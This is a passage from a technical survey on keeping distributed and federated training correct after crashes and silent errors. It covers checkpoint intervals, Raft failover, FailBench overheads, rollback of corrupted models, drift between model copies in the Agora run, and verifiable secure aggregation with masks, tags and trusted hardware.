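- the clients in the current round, their example counts and the updates received so far, or their running total
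- any record of past behaviour that the server uses to choose or exclude clients

Adam keeps two extra numbers for every parameter, so a 2 GB model needs about 6 GB of storage.

A machine can rebuild a missing or outdated optimiser state over many training steps. In the training run that *Agora* describes, a machine joining with an old copy of this state computes gradients for 100 steps before its results count. One of Adam's averages keeps 95% of its old value at each step, so after 100 steps only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, of the outdated value remains.

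The server can also crash while saving a checkpoint, so it should write each one to a new file, check the file's hash, and only then delete an old checkpoint.

### Checkpoints, a state store or Raft

Periodic checkpoints are the simplest method, provided the server stores them on another machine. *Multi-FedLS* (Brum, de Castro and colleagues, 2023) uses them to run federated learning on cheap cloud machines that the provider may withdraw at any time. The system saves the weights of the server and the clients. When a machine is lost, a scheduler picks a new one and restarts the task there.

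A server can instead write all its state to a durable external database, as in the federated learning framework *Flotilla* (Banerjee, Modi and colleagues, 2025). The clients keep nothing that a new server would need. In a test, a second server took over and resumed training within 820 milliseconds of detecting the failure. The total interruption also includes detection time, so it would be about 31 seconds if detection took 30. Flotilla also saves the shared model, so a temporary failure undoes at most one round of training.

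This kind of recovery was not standard in 2025. According to Banerjee and colleagues, users of six other frameworks, including Flower and TensorFlow Federated, had to program server restarts themselves. An external store also becomes a single point of failure unless the operator replicates it.

In Meta's analytics system, whose design drew on the company's PAPAYA system for federated learning, an aggregator adds each phone's report to a running total and then discards the report. It therefore saves a snapshot of the total periodically. If the aggregator fails, a coordinator assigns its job to another aggregator, which continues from the latest snapshot. If the coordinator fails, a new one starts from the old one's stored state.

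Because a partial total may reveal something about individual people, the system can encrypt snapshots of the total so that only a protected area of another processor, running the same program, can read them. A separate group of protected machines holds the keys, and a snapshot becomes unreadable only if most of those machines fail.

A crash still loses the reports that arrived after the last snapshot, and phones that have received an acknowledgement won't send theirs again. A server could avoid this loss by acknowledging reports only after saving them. Srinivas and colleagues built the system for statistics that need only one or a few rounds, so their experience with it doesn't show how long it takes to save and reload a large model.

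Raft, a consensus protocol for machines that may crash, keeps copies of the state on several machines. A leader records every change in a numbered log and sends each change to the others. A change becomes final once a majority has stored it. If the others stop receiving messages from the leader, one of them requests votes to replace it. Machines do not vote for a candidate whose log is behind their own, so the new leader has every final change.

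One extension of the Flower framework uses Raft to replace a failed aggregator. Every machine runs the same program, which contains the code for both aggregating and training. In the demonstration, four processes on one computer elect one of themselves as aggregator, and the other three train a small image model. Four machines need three votes for a majority, so they can survive only one crash, the same number as three machines. Operators can use the demonstration as a starting point for their own tests, but it runs a single round by default, so it is not evidence of reliability over a long run.

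| Method | How a new server gets the state | Work lost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic checkpoints | Loads the latest copy | Everything since that copy | Needs a separate way to appoint the server |
| External state store | Reads it from the store | At most one round in Flotilla | The store can fail |
| Raft | Already has it | Changes that no majority had stored | Sends every change to every machine |

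Sending a 2 GB model with its Adam averages to four other machines would add 24 GB of traffic per round. It makes more sense to keep the large files in replicated storage and use Raft only for the round number, the files' hashes and the identity of the current server. Promoting a client to aggregator also raises a privacy problem, because one hospital would receive the other hospitals' updates.

### What FailBench measured

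Aljbab and Barrak compared eight recovery mechanisms across seven ways of organising training: a parameter server, ring all-reduce, tree all-reduce, splitting the model by layers, splitting individual layers, gossip between neighbours, and a hybrid of three methods. Six of the mechanisms save or copy the training state. The table gives their overhead for an image model with 205 MB of state per GPU, trained with ring all-reduce.

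| Mechanism | Extra training time | Restore time | Steps lost on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save to disk every 100 steps | 0.5% | 155 ms | 50 |
| Save to disk in the background | 1.2% | 300 ms | 50 |
| Copy to another machine's memory every 100 steps | 3.8% | 17 ms | 50 |
| Copy to two machines' memory | 6.8% | 17 ms | 50 |
| Copy to another machine's memory every step | 372% | 17 ms | 0.5 |
| Save only after a warning of failure | 0% | 902 ms | About 0 |

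The other two mechanisms store nothing and add no overhead until something fails. One divides the failed worker's data among the remaining workers, and the other forms a smaller group of workers.

Aljbab and Barrak calculated most of the restore times from the amount of data and the connection speed, so these are lower limits. Real restores in a separate test took 20% to 120% longer. They expect noticing the failure and reconnecting the machines to add two to ten seconds, and repeating 50 lost steps takes another 5.6 seconds. The difference between restoring in 17 and 155 milliseconds therefore hardly matters, and copying to memory would finish a job sooner than saving to disk only if failures occurred roughly every four seconds.

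Larger models changed the overhead considerably. With about 2.6 GB of state per GPU, copying to memory every 100 steps added between 14% and 176% to the training time. In the worst case, each copy took almost six seconds, while 100 training steps took about three. Saving after a warning still added no time in normal operation, but each emergency save took around ten seconds, and most crashes give no warning.

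Recovery requires both a good copy of the state and surviving machines that can use it. In a few trial runs, training halted even with two copies, which should protect against two simultaneous crashes, because the workers were stuck waiting for the crashed machines before the program could use the second copy. Of the arrangements tested with several crashes, only gossip recovered consistently.

FailBench's figures help an operator estimate the overhead of saving state, but FailBench never crashed the parameter server itself. The operator therefore still has to test server failover, preferably by killing the server in the middle of a round.

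### How often to save

Frequent checkpoints take time, while rare ones mean repeating more work after a crash. If saving takes $C$ minutes, the server saves every $T$ minutes and crashes come every $F$ minutes on average, the share of time lost is about

$$\frac{C}{T}+\frac{T}{2F}$$

The first term is the time spent saving. The second is the repeated work, because a crash comes halfway between two checkpoints on average. The total is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives

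$$T=\sqrt{2CF}$$

Aljbab and Barrak credit the theory to Young (1974) and Daly (2006). The formula is an approximation that works when saving takes much less time than the average gap between crashes. Restart time doesn't affect the best interval, since every crash adds the same delay regardless of $T$.

If saving takes two minutes and crashes come once a day, the best interval is √(2 × 2 × 1,440), or about 76 minutes. The exact value isn't critical:

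| Interval | Time spent saving | Repeated work | Total lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 6.7% | 1.0% | 7.7% |
| 76 minutes | 2.6% | 2.6% | 5.3% |
| 4 hours | 0.8% | 8.3% | 9.2% |

Large clusters fail much more often. *Agora* cites Meta's figure of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3, or about one every three hours. If each save paused training for two minutes, the best interval between saves would be 27 minutes, and the run would still lose almost 15% of its time. Engineers therefore try to save without pausing training. *Checkmate* (Bhardwaj, Wang and colleagues) does this after every step by copying the gradients as they cross the network, which contain the information needed to update a saved copy of the model.

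A federated server can usually write its checkpoint while the clients train. Saving then adds almost no time, so the server may as well save after every round.

### A perfect copy of a wrong model

Raft replicates whatever model the leader records, even if it is wrong. If a bit flips in a new model before the leader records it, the other machines store the wrong value, and any replacement leader continues from it. Comparing copies or checking hashes does not reveal the error, because the copies all match and the hashes are correct for the wrong value.

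The followers can't correct the leader's mistake by voting, because they store the leader's result without computing the mean themselves. Checkmate replicates part of the calculation. A copy that applies the gradients itself should be unaffected by an error in another machine's update step, but it would include any error already in the gradients.

torchft restores a returning worker by copying from a healthy worker's memory. In one demonstration, PyTorch's developers turned off checkpoints entirely because saving and loading them took much longer than copying from a peer. That is reasonable for crashes, but after silent corruption there would be no earlier model to return to.

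### How far back the checkpoints must reach

Suppose the server saves every $T$ minutes and keeps the latest $K$ copies. Just after a save, the oldest copy is $(K-1)T$ minutes old. If a check finds an error $D$ minutes after it entered the model, the oldest copy is certain to predate the error only if

$$(K-1)\,T > D$$

A single copy can never meet this condition. If the server saves a copy every 76 minutes and a fault can go undetected for up to 24 hours, it needs 20 copies, which take up 120 GB for a 6 GB state. In the maze simulations by Wan and colleagues, it would have needed 12 copies.

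The saved copies of the model need to reach back as far as the longest delay the operator expects between a fault and its detection. Tests with injected errors can help estimate this delay, but an intermittent fault like those at ByteDance may go undetected for a month. To reach back that far without storing hundreds of copies, the server can keep fewer of the older ones, for example at ages of roughly 1, 2, 4 and 8 intervals, doubling each time. About ten copies then cover a week at 76-minute intervals. With this spacing, the operator may have to go back about twice as far as necessary.

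Saving more often does little to reduce the work lost to corruption. If an error goes unnoticed for 24 hours, the newest clean copy is on average 24 hours and 38 minutes old when the error is found. Halving the time between saves reduces that loss by only 19 minutes, while a check that finds errors within one round reduces it by almost a full day.

### Rollback, replay and quarantine

Once a check has confirmed a corrupted result, the operator can restore the model as follows:

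1. Stop sending out models, and keep the current state, stored updates and logs as evidence.
2. Take the suspected device out of service, so that it can't repeat the error during recovery.
3. On another device, replay the training between successive checkpoints and find the earliest stretch that doesn't reproduce the saved result.
4. Restore the complete state from the checkpoint before that stretch, including the optimiser's state.
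5. Give the restored run a new number, so that the server rejects late updates based on the corrupted model.
6. Repeat the lost rounds, and mark the later checkpoints so that no automatic restart will load them.
7. Test the device with the calculation that failed, and don't return it to service just because it passes a general test.

The third step needs care because a matching replay doesn't prove that the model is correct. If an error occurs in round 43 but no new one occurs between rounds 50 and 60, a replay from the round 50 checkpoint will match the round 60 checkpoint even though both are wrong. The operator has to check every stretch back to a model known to be correct, but different machines can replay different stretches at the same time.

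In federated learning, the server can redo only its own calculations. Suppose it saves the model every ten rounds, miscalculates it in round 43 and discovers the error after round 57. It restores the checkpoint from round 40. If it kept the clients' updates from rounds 41 to 43, it can average them again, because the clients computed them from correct models. The clients computed the updates for rounds 44 to 57 from a corrupted model, so they have to repeat the training for those rounds.

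Storing the updates from 100 clients for 20 rounds takes 4 TB if the model is 2 GB. A server that keeps only the latest round's updates can still repair an error it finds before the clients finish training.

The operator must restore the momentum too, because an error in it accumulates over later rounds. If momentum keeps 90% of its value each round, an error of size $e$ adds $e$ to the next step, then $0.9e$, then $0.81e$, and so on. Together, these errors shift the model by $10e$ times the learning rate.

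The operator may reasonably continue training without restoring an earlier model if the error is much smaller than a normal training step and the faulty device is no longer in use, since training often corrects small deviations. This is riskier near the end of training.

### When the workers' copies drift apart

Suppose two workers that use all-reduce should both hold 0.50 for some parameter after a step, but an error in the exchange gives one of them a wrong total and it ends up with 0.52. In the next step, both receive the same total and change their parameters by the same amount. The gap of 0.02 remains because the workers exchange gradients and never compare parameters.

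Later errors add to the gap. With the simplest optimiser, the gap between two workers after $t$ steps is

$$\Delta_t=\eta\sum_{s=1}^{t} e_s$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $e_s$ is the difference between the totals they received in step $s$. If the errors have random signs, 100 of them typically produce a gap ten times as large as one error. If they all point in the same direction, the gap is 100 times as large. Each worker also computes its gradient from a different model, so the total is no longer the correct gradient for any of them.

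*Identifying and Mitigating Errors in Gradient Aggregation of Distributed Data Parallel Training* analyses how differences between copies of the model accumulate, both mathematically and in experiments with ResNet, GPT-2 and LLaMA-2. Its remedy, PAFT, resynchronises the copies more often when they differ more. It does this while training continues, to reduce the delay.

The formula above suggests that if errors with random signs double in size, the workers have to synchronise four times as often to keep the gap below the same limit, because the gap grows with the square root of the number of steps. If the errors all point in one direction, synchronising twice as often is enough.

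Workers can resynchronise by comparing hashes of their model copies and copying the version that most of them hold. This works because healthy copies should be identical in ordinary all-reduce with a fixed order of operations. If four copies hold 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.90 for the same parameter, the majority version gives every worker 0.50, whereas averaging would give 0.60 and copying the last one would give 0.90. The operator can also use the mismatched hash to identify which machine or connection to investigate.

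Sending parameters instead of gradients keeps the workers' copies of the model close without a separate repair step. Weintraub and colleagues studied a system in which each worker updates one part of the model and sends the new values to all the others. A worker that misses a message keeps its old values until the next message replaces them. If one in ten messages is lost at random, the chance of missing three in a row is one in a thousand, and the average gap between copies stays bounded however long training lasts. When they trained LLaMA-2 7B on 64 accelerators, losing 10% of the messages raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 1.2% on new text, and losing 40% raised it by 6.7%. These tests simulated missing messages, not corrupted ones, which would overwrite correct values with wrong ones.

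Comparing copies of the model cannot reveal an error that reached all of them. *From Tool State to Scientific Action* (2026) describes experiments in which a deviation on one machine entered an all-reduce. In all 96 runs with synchronised training, the copies still agreed with one another. In one run with eight workers, all 63 recorded losses were identical to those of a reference run, but 30,411 parameters differed.

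### Failed averaging in the Agora run

*Agora* shows how copies drift in practice. Between May and June 2026, the company Pluralis trained a language model with 8.6 billion parameters over the internet for 40 days, using its own machines and 330 from outside contributors. The model had seven stages, each with several copies on different machines. Every 20 steps, the copies of a stage averaged 5% of their parameters, so averaging all of them took 400 steps.

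Only Pluralis's own machines computed the averages, because a contributor that quit halfway through would have left part of the model unaveraged for everyone. Contributors often did not receive all the averages. In one stage with 16 copies, a machine commonly received averages from only three of the four machines that computed them, and kept its own values for the rest.

The variance between the copies, which is the square of the typical gap, grew in proportion to the time since the last average, as the formula for random errors predicts. In the stage with 16 copies, it rose sharply around steps 10,000, 40,000 and 50,000, when many exchanges failed. The next successful average removed the extra variance. A stage that ran only on Pluralis's machines had almost no failed exchanges and no such peaks.

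*Agora* reports that these peaks had no measurable effect on the training loss. It also reports a disturbance in the loss near step 40,000, which it attributes to many contributors leaving at once. The loss recovered within a few thousand steps. The peaks and the departures happened at about the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. Pluralis measured the differences only between its own machines, so the contributors' copies had probably drifted further.

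In tests on a smaller model with about one billion parameters, training became worse when fewer than about 85% of the copies took part in the averaging, and it recovered after the failing machines left. In the main run, a machine shut itself down if it failed in two of the last three averaging rounds. A returning contributor with an outdated copy received averages for 400 steps, one full cycle, before it did any training. It then spent 100 steps rebuilding its optimiser state before its parameters counted in the average.

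In this run, some values were lost, but none were known to be wrong. A machine shut itself down if it found invalid numbers in its gradients, but a wrong value that looked normal would have entered the average.

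## Checking the server without exposing clients' updates

Most of the defences so far need the server to read each client's update, to filter it, repeat a calculation or forward it to another server. This may be unacceptable in federated learning, because someone who has an update can sometimes reconstruct the data used to compute it. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that gives the server access to the sum of the updates but not to any individual update.

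### Masks that cancel in the sum

The common version, which Bonawitz and colleagues introduced in 2017, hides each update behind random numbers called masks. Every pair of clients agrees on a secret and uses it to generate the same mask. One of the two adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it. In the notation of Bottoni, Zizzo and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiability and Privacy in Federated Learning through Context-Hiding Multi-Key Homomorphic Authenticators*, slightly simplified, client $u$ sends

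$$\tilde x_u=x_u+\sum_{v>u}r_{uv}-\sum_{v<u}r_{uv}$$

where $x_u$ is its update and $r_{uv}$ is the mask it shares with client $v$. Each mask appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the masks cancel when the server adds everything up.

Suppose three clients have the updates 5, 7 and 9, and all arithmetic is modulo 100, so −11 becomes 89. Clients 1 and 2 share the mask 30, clients 1 and 3 share 41, and clients 2 and 3 share 12.

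| Client | Update | Calculation | Value sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 + 30 + 41 | 76 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 − 30 + 12 = −11 | 89 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 − 41 − 12 = −44 | 56 |

The values sent add up to 221, and the last two digits, 21, are the correct sum. The server cannot infer anything about a client's update from a single value such as 76, because any update could produce that value with the right masks.

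Clients must convert their updates to integers, which loses some precision. In tests on three image datasets, Bottoni and colleagues found that keeping four decimal places gave the same accuracy as ordinary training. Keeping only two cut accuracy on CIFAR-10-style photographs from 79% to 10%.

If client 3 disconnects before sending its value, the server gets 76 + 89 = 165, or 65 modulo 100, instead of the correct sum of 12, because the masks 41 and 12 are left over. Clients therefore give one another shares of their secrets in advance. A share is a piece of a secret that is useless until enough pieces are combined. The remaining clients send the server their shares of client 3's secrets, and the server uses them to rebuild the two masks and subtract them. The server could then unmask client 3's update if it arrived late, so the protocol adds another mask to each update.

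In *Learning from Failures* (2022), Mansouri, Önen and Ben Jaballah present a protocol that cuts the number of exchanges with the server from four to two and recovers when up to a third of the clients fail. They explicitly exclude attacks that change the result. A protocol described as "fault-tolerant secure aggregation" may therefore handle missing clients without protecting against a wrong sum.

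Masks also make some client errors much worse. If a hardware fault changes one bit of a client's secret, the client generates a completely different mask, which no longer cancels. The whole sum becomes random, and the server can't identify which client caused it.

### What the server can no longer check

Suppose client 3 sends 900 instead of 9, in a system that allows larger numbers. The server gets only the sum, 912, which gives a mean of 304. Without the separate values 5, 7 and 900, it can't take the median or compute the distances that Krum needs. DiverseFL avoids this problem by letting a protected part of the processor inspect each update.

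Some protocols make each client prove that its values lie within an allowed range without revealing them. A limit of 100 would block the 900 but let through 90 in place of 9.

A linear check on the sum still works because each client can mask its checksum in the same way as its update. The server learns only the total of the checksums, which it compares with the checksum of its result. The numbers are integers, so the two must match exactly.

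### How two correct sums can reveal an update

Replicating the server can expose a client's update. If one server sums the updates of clients 1, 2 and 3 and gets 21, and another sums those of clients 1 and 2 and gets 12, the difference is client 3's update, 9. This can happen even when both servers work correctly, for example if client 3's update reaches one server just before the deadline and the other just after it.

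The same delay can disrupt a vote between replicas, but here the damage is permanent because nobody can ensure that the servers erase the two sums. The servers must therefore agree on the list of clients before they remove any masks. A server that restarts a round after a crash must take the same precaution. If the clients resend their old updates and one client is now missing, the difference between the old and new sums reveals that client's update.

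### A protocol for faulty servers that don't agree

In January 2026, Del Pozzo, Desreumaux and colleagues (2026), in *Asynchronous Secure Federated Learning with Byzantine aggregators*, proposed a way to prevent this leak without consensus. Their protocol needs $n \ge 3t+1$ aggregators to tolerate $t$ Byzantine ones. It assumes that clients may crash but never send false updates, that messages may take any length of time but always arrive, and that the correct aggregators don't pool what they learn. A round works as follows:

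1. A public formula divides the clients into clusters of equal size that don't overlap. Each cluster has one aggregator as its coordinator, and the formula reshuffles the clusters every round.
2. Each client computes a gradient, shortens it if it exceeds a length limit, adds some random noise and masks the result. It splits the secret behind the mask into encrypted shares, one for each aggregator, and sends everything to its coordinator.
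3. The coordinator selects $\rho$ clients from its cluster, preferring those it has used least often, and passes their shares on. The other aggregators add up the shares they receive and return the totals. With totals from $n-t$ aggregators, the coordinator can remove the combined mask from the sum of the $\rho$ gradients.
4. The coordinators exchange these sums. Each one waits for sums from $n-t$ aggregators, averages them and updates its model.
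5. The other aggregators check the calculation and sign it. In the next round, clients accept a model only if it carries enough signatures to guarantee that at least one correct aggregator checked it.

Because the clusters don't overlap, subtracting one cluster's sum from another's never isolates a client. A faulty coordinator could still request two sums from its own cluster that differ by one client, and subtract them to isolate that client's update. With four aggregators, each sum requires totals from three. As in replica voting with four servers, any two groups of three share a correct member, which won't contribute to a second, different sum.

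The aggregators never settle on one model. Suppose the four clusters have averages of 1, 2, 3 and 4. An aggregator that receives the lowest three computes an average of 2, and one that receives the highest three computes 3. Clients therefore can't compare hashes and need the signatures instead. Reshuffling gradually mixes the clients' contributions, which keeps the models from drifting apart. However, Del Pozzo and colleagues' convergence argument, like the proof for Fed-MS, relies on bowl-shaped error functions.

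The noise provides differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much the published result can reveal about any one record. Each client adds noise with variance $\sigma^2/\rho$ to every coordinate, so the noise in the sum has variance

$$\sigma^2=\frac{T\,C^2\,\alpha}{2\,\varepsilon}$$

where $T$ is the largest number of times the system may use one client's updates, $C$ is the length limit, $\varepsilon$ is the privacy budget (a smaller budget gives more privacy) and $\alpha$ is a parameter of the privacy definition. With $\rho=64$, each client adds noise with an eighth of the total standard deviation. Selecting only half of each cluster roughly halves $T$, which reduces the noise by about 30%.

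Del Pozzo and colleagues tested the protocol by simulating the messages and training a model of about 26,000 parameters on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. In one test, they divided 1,500 clients into fast ones, which held only the digits 0 to 4, and slow ones, which held only 5 to 9. When the server took whichever updates came first, the model's accuracy never exceeded 50%. Preferring rarely used clients raised accuracy to between 80% and 95%. This test used a single aggregator and no privacy noise.

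In other tests, training had up to 300 rounds to reach 80% accuracy. With $\rho=64$, the new protocol reached it with one aggregator even at $\varepsilon=3$, but with four aggregators it needed $\varepsilon$ of at least 5. FLDP, an earlier private method, never reached 80% accuracy in these settings. At $\varepsilon=8$, the new protocol always outperformed FLDP but took three to five times as many rounds as FLDP without noise. Adding aggregators slowed training because dividing the clients into smaller clusters requires more noise.

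These results are encouraging for privacy but provide little evidence about faulty servers. The tests varied the number of aggregators, but no misbehaving aggregators were described. The tests also counted rounds instead of measuring how long the cryptography took. The 80% accuracy target is low for MNIST, since ordinary federated training reached 97.5% in Bottoni and colleagues' tests.

### Making a false sum detectable

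A masked checksum reveals most accidental errors, but a malicious server can choose errors that cancel. In 2024, Karakoç, Küpçü and Önen, in *Fault Tolerant and Malicious Secure Federated Learning*, described three protocols for a single server. All three hide the updates, cope with missing clients and check that each value is within range, but they trust the server to different degrees:

| Protocol | What it assumes about the server | Can others detect a false sum? |
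|---|---|---|
| FULLSA1 | Follows the protocol and reports the true sum | No |
| FULLSA2 | Follows the protocol but may report a false sum | Yes |
| FULLSA3 | May misbehave at any point | Yes |

In FULLSA2, each client sends a tag along with its masked value. Leaving out an extra random term that the server later removes, the tag for the value $x_i$ in round $t$ is

$$\sigma_i=H(t)^{k_i}\,(g_1^{a})^{x_i}$$

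Here $H(t)$ is a value computed from the round number, $k_i$ is the client's own secret key, and $g_1^a$ is a secret that all the clients know and the server doesn't. Multiplying powers adds their exponents, so the server can multiply the tags to get a tag $\sigma$ for the sum. Anyone with the public verification key can then test a reported sum $X$:

$$e(\sigma,g_2)=e\big(H(t),\,g_2^{\sum k_i}\big)\;e\big(g_1^{X},\,g_2^{a}\big)$$

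The function $e$, called a pairing, multiplies the exponents of its two inputs. Suppose $H(t)$ is $g_1^4$, $a$ is 7, the clients' keys are 2, 3 and 5, and their values are again 5, 7 and 9. The exponents of the three tags are 43, 61 and 83, which add up to 187. For the correct sum of 21, the right-hand side is 4 × 10 + 7 × 21 = 187. If the server reports 22, the right-hand side is 194 and the test fails. In practice the numbers are so large that nobody can work back from a power to its exponent.

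The same test would catch a hardware error in the sum. However, one dishonest client can help the server defeat it by giving the server $g_1^a$. The server can then add 1 to the sum and multiply the tag by $g_1^a$, and the two sides of the equation will still match. The security proofs cover malicious clients and a malicious server separately, but not together.

The method is also slow for large models, because every parameter has its own tag and test. Karakoç and colleagues measured 10.77 milliseconds for one pairing on an old laptop processor. At three pairings per parameter, checking a million parameters one by one would take about nine hours. They estimate that the tags roughly double the resources FULLSA1 needs. They give no figure for FULLSA3, but expect it to need considerably more because it relies on zero-knowledge proofs.

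### Cheaper ways to check a sum

Bottoni and colleagues reduce the work by signing long columns of parameters instead of single values. The server can combine the clients' signatures into one that is valid only for the sum. On a machine with 32 virtual processors, a client took 2.8 seconds to sign a million parameters in ten columns and about 10 milliseconds to check the result. The server combined signatures from 1,000 clients in 15 milliseconds. The 10-millisecond measurement is worth repeating, since the check has to cover all million parameters.

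A homomorphic hash is a short value that clients can combine without seeing the data behind it. Suppose the hash of an update $(x, y)$ is $2^x \times 3^y$. The hashes of (1, 2) and (3, 4) are 18 and 648. Their product, 11,664, is the hash of the sum, (4, 6). Real systems use much larger numbers and keep only a remainder, so that nobody can easily find another update with the same hash. They must also hide the individual hashes, because the server could otherwise use them to test guesses about an update. Bottoni and colleagues point out that clients in one such system, LightVeriFL, must first exchange commitments to their hashes with one another, which adds traffic.

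Secret random weights make the check much faster. In *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning* (Zhou, 2026), each client multiplies its parameters by weights that neither of two servers knows, then adds the products to get a tag. The tag works like an ordinary checksum, except that the server can't choose errors that cancel. Suppose three clients have the updates (1, 2), (3, 4) and (5, 6), the secret weights are 17 and 58, and the clients keep only the remainder after dividing by 101. Their tags are 32, 81 and 29, which add up to 142, or 41 after dividing by 101 and keeping the remainder. The correct sum, (9, 12), also gives 41. The false sum (10, 11) would pass a plain checksum, but here it gives 0.

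Zhou compared the time per client for 20,000 parameters with the times for two earlier methods, OPSA and RVFL. OPSA uses pairings and a protected area of the processor, and RVFL uses large random matrices.

| Method | Making the tag | Checking the sum | Size of the tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou's secret weights | 8.2 ms | 9.5 ms | 8 bytes |
| OPSA | 32.9 ms | 32.3 ms | 152 bytes |
| RVFL | 6.2 s | 5.3 s | 160 kB |

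The comparison with OPSA is only approximate, because Zhou took OPSA's figures from the original paper, which used different hardware. A homomorphic hash should take about as much computation as OPSA's tags, since both need exponentiation, a slow operation, for every parameter.

Zhou's check took 38 milliseconds for 80,000 parameters. At that rate, a billion parameters would take about eight minutes, though this was a single-threaded Python program. The upload is a bigger obstacle because each parameter takes eight bytes, so a billion-parameter model would need 8 GB instead of the 2 GB it normally takes in a 16-bit format. Like FULLSA2, the scheme can't detect a false sum if a client helps the server. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) describes a similar check for hospitals, in which a separate "notary" supplies the value that the clients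 compare with the result.

A zero-knowledge proof lets others verify that a calculation is correct without seeing its inputs. In principle it can cover a median as well as a sum, whereas none of the linear checks can cover a median. Measured proving times for a server's sum are hard to find. *ZKP-FedEval* (2025) reports 0.4 to 0.5 seconds per client for a small MNIST model, but its proofs show that the model's error on a client's data is below a limit, not that the server's sum is correct. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) gives only estimated times for its proofs. An operator who needs only a correct sum has little reason to use zero-knowledge proofs.

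*Repurposing Backdoors for Good* (2026) checks the server with a hidden marker instead of a proof. In each round, one secretly chosen client trains the marker into its update and then looks for it in the new model. This could expose a server that leaves out that client's update, but a wrong value elsewhere in the model might well leave the marker intact and go unnoticed.

When any of these checks fails, the clients know only that the round is bad. If the server has kept the masked updates, it can add them up again without weakening privacy, as long as it uses exactly the same set of clients. Making a separate tag for each block of parameters would show which block contains the error.

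### What a trusted execution environment proves

A trusted execution environment, such as DiverseFL's enclave, is a protected area of a processor. Clients can send it encrypted updates, which the program inside can decrypt and filter using a median or any other method. This removes the conflict between filtering and privacy without the heavy cryptography.

Before sending anything, a client asks for an attestation. The processor hashes the program it has loaded and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. The client checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the published program. If the hashes match, the client knows that the right program is running on a genuine chip.

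The attestation doesn't show that the chip calculates correctly. Suppose the program computes a median of 0.5, but a defective circuit changes it to 1.0. The program hasn't changed, so its hash and the signature are still valid. The protected area may sign the wrong model, and every client will accept it. Encrypting the memory doesn't help either, because the processor has to decrypt the numbers before adding them.

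An operator can run the same attested program on two machines and compare hashes of the results, or have the program repeat its calculation. The operator can't inspect the updates after an error, so the program must include these checks from the start. Zhou also notes that such hardware isn't always available and is vulnerable to side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from signs such as timing or power use.

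### Splitting each update between two servers

*DSFL* (Herath, Rahulamathavan and colleagues, 2025) hides updates without special hardware or masks between clients. Each client adds random noise to its update for one server and subtracts the same noise for the other. If the update is 0.5 and the noise is 13, the servers receive 13.5 and −12.5, whose average is 0.5. Each server adds up what it receives, and together they can compute the average model. The numbers need a more precise format than bfloat16, which can represent only multiples of 0.125 between 16 and 32, a size the noise often reaches. With noise of 20, an update of 0.05 would disappear because bfloat16 would round 20.05 to 20.

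DSFL also filters updates without inspecting them individually. The servers average the updates in several small, overlapping groups of clients and measure how far each group's average is from the overall average. A client whose groups are unusually far away gets a bad score, and the servers exclude the clients with the most unusual scores from the final average.

Herath and colleagues designed DSFL to fix a weakness in an earlier design, LSFL, in which a single client could help one server work out every other client's update. In the abstract, they make the broader claim that DSFL removes LSFL's need for servers that follow the protocol and don't collude, but their security analysis still assumes both.

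A server can sometimes work out one client's update even when the group averages give it fewer equations than there are clients, which their privacy argument assumes is impossible. In the earlier example, the sums 21 and 12 give only two equations for three unknowns, but they still reveal client 3's update. The filter can cause the same leak. Suppose there are ten clients and DSFL leaves out one. The server that builds the model knows the average of all ten, say 0.50, and the average of the remaining nine, say 0.45. The excluded client's update must be 10 × 0.50 − 9 × 0.45 = 0.95. In the main experiments, DSFL left out two of ten clients, which would reveal only the sum of their updates.

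With 20% of clients malicious, DSFL reached 97.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 52.6% for ordinary averaging and 97.5% for LSFL. The 9.39% for ordinary averaging that the abstract compares with DSFL's result comes from CIFAR-100, a harder dataset. With ten clients, a DSFL round took 55.9 milliseconds and used 1,088 kB, a little over twice as much as ordinary averaging. A method that computes on encrypted updates took about a second and used 13.2 MB.

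Each of DSFL's two servers holds half of the information, so neither can replace the other. Training stops if either one crashes, and a wrong sum on either one produces a wrong model without the protocol detecting it. Zhou's design also needs both servers, but its clients would detect the wrong sum. *PRoVeFL* (2026) extends such checks to filtering. Its servers filter encrypted updates and verify one another's work. If a check fails, an honest server withholds its part of the decryption, so nobody can read the faulty result.
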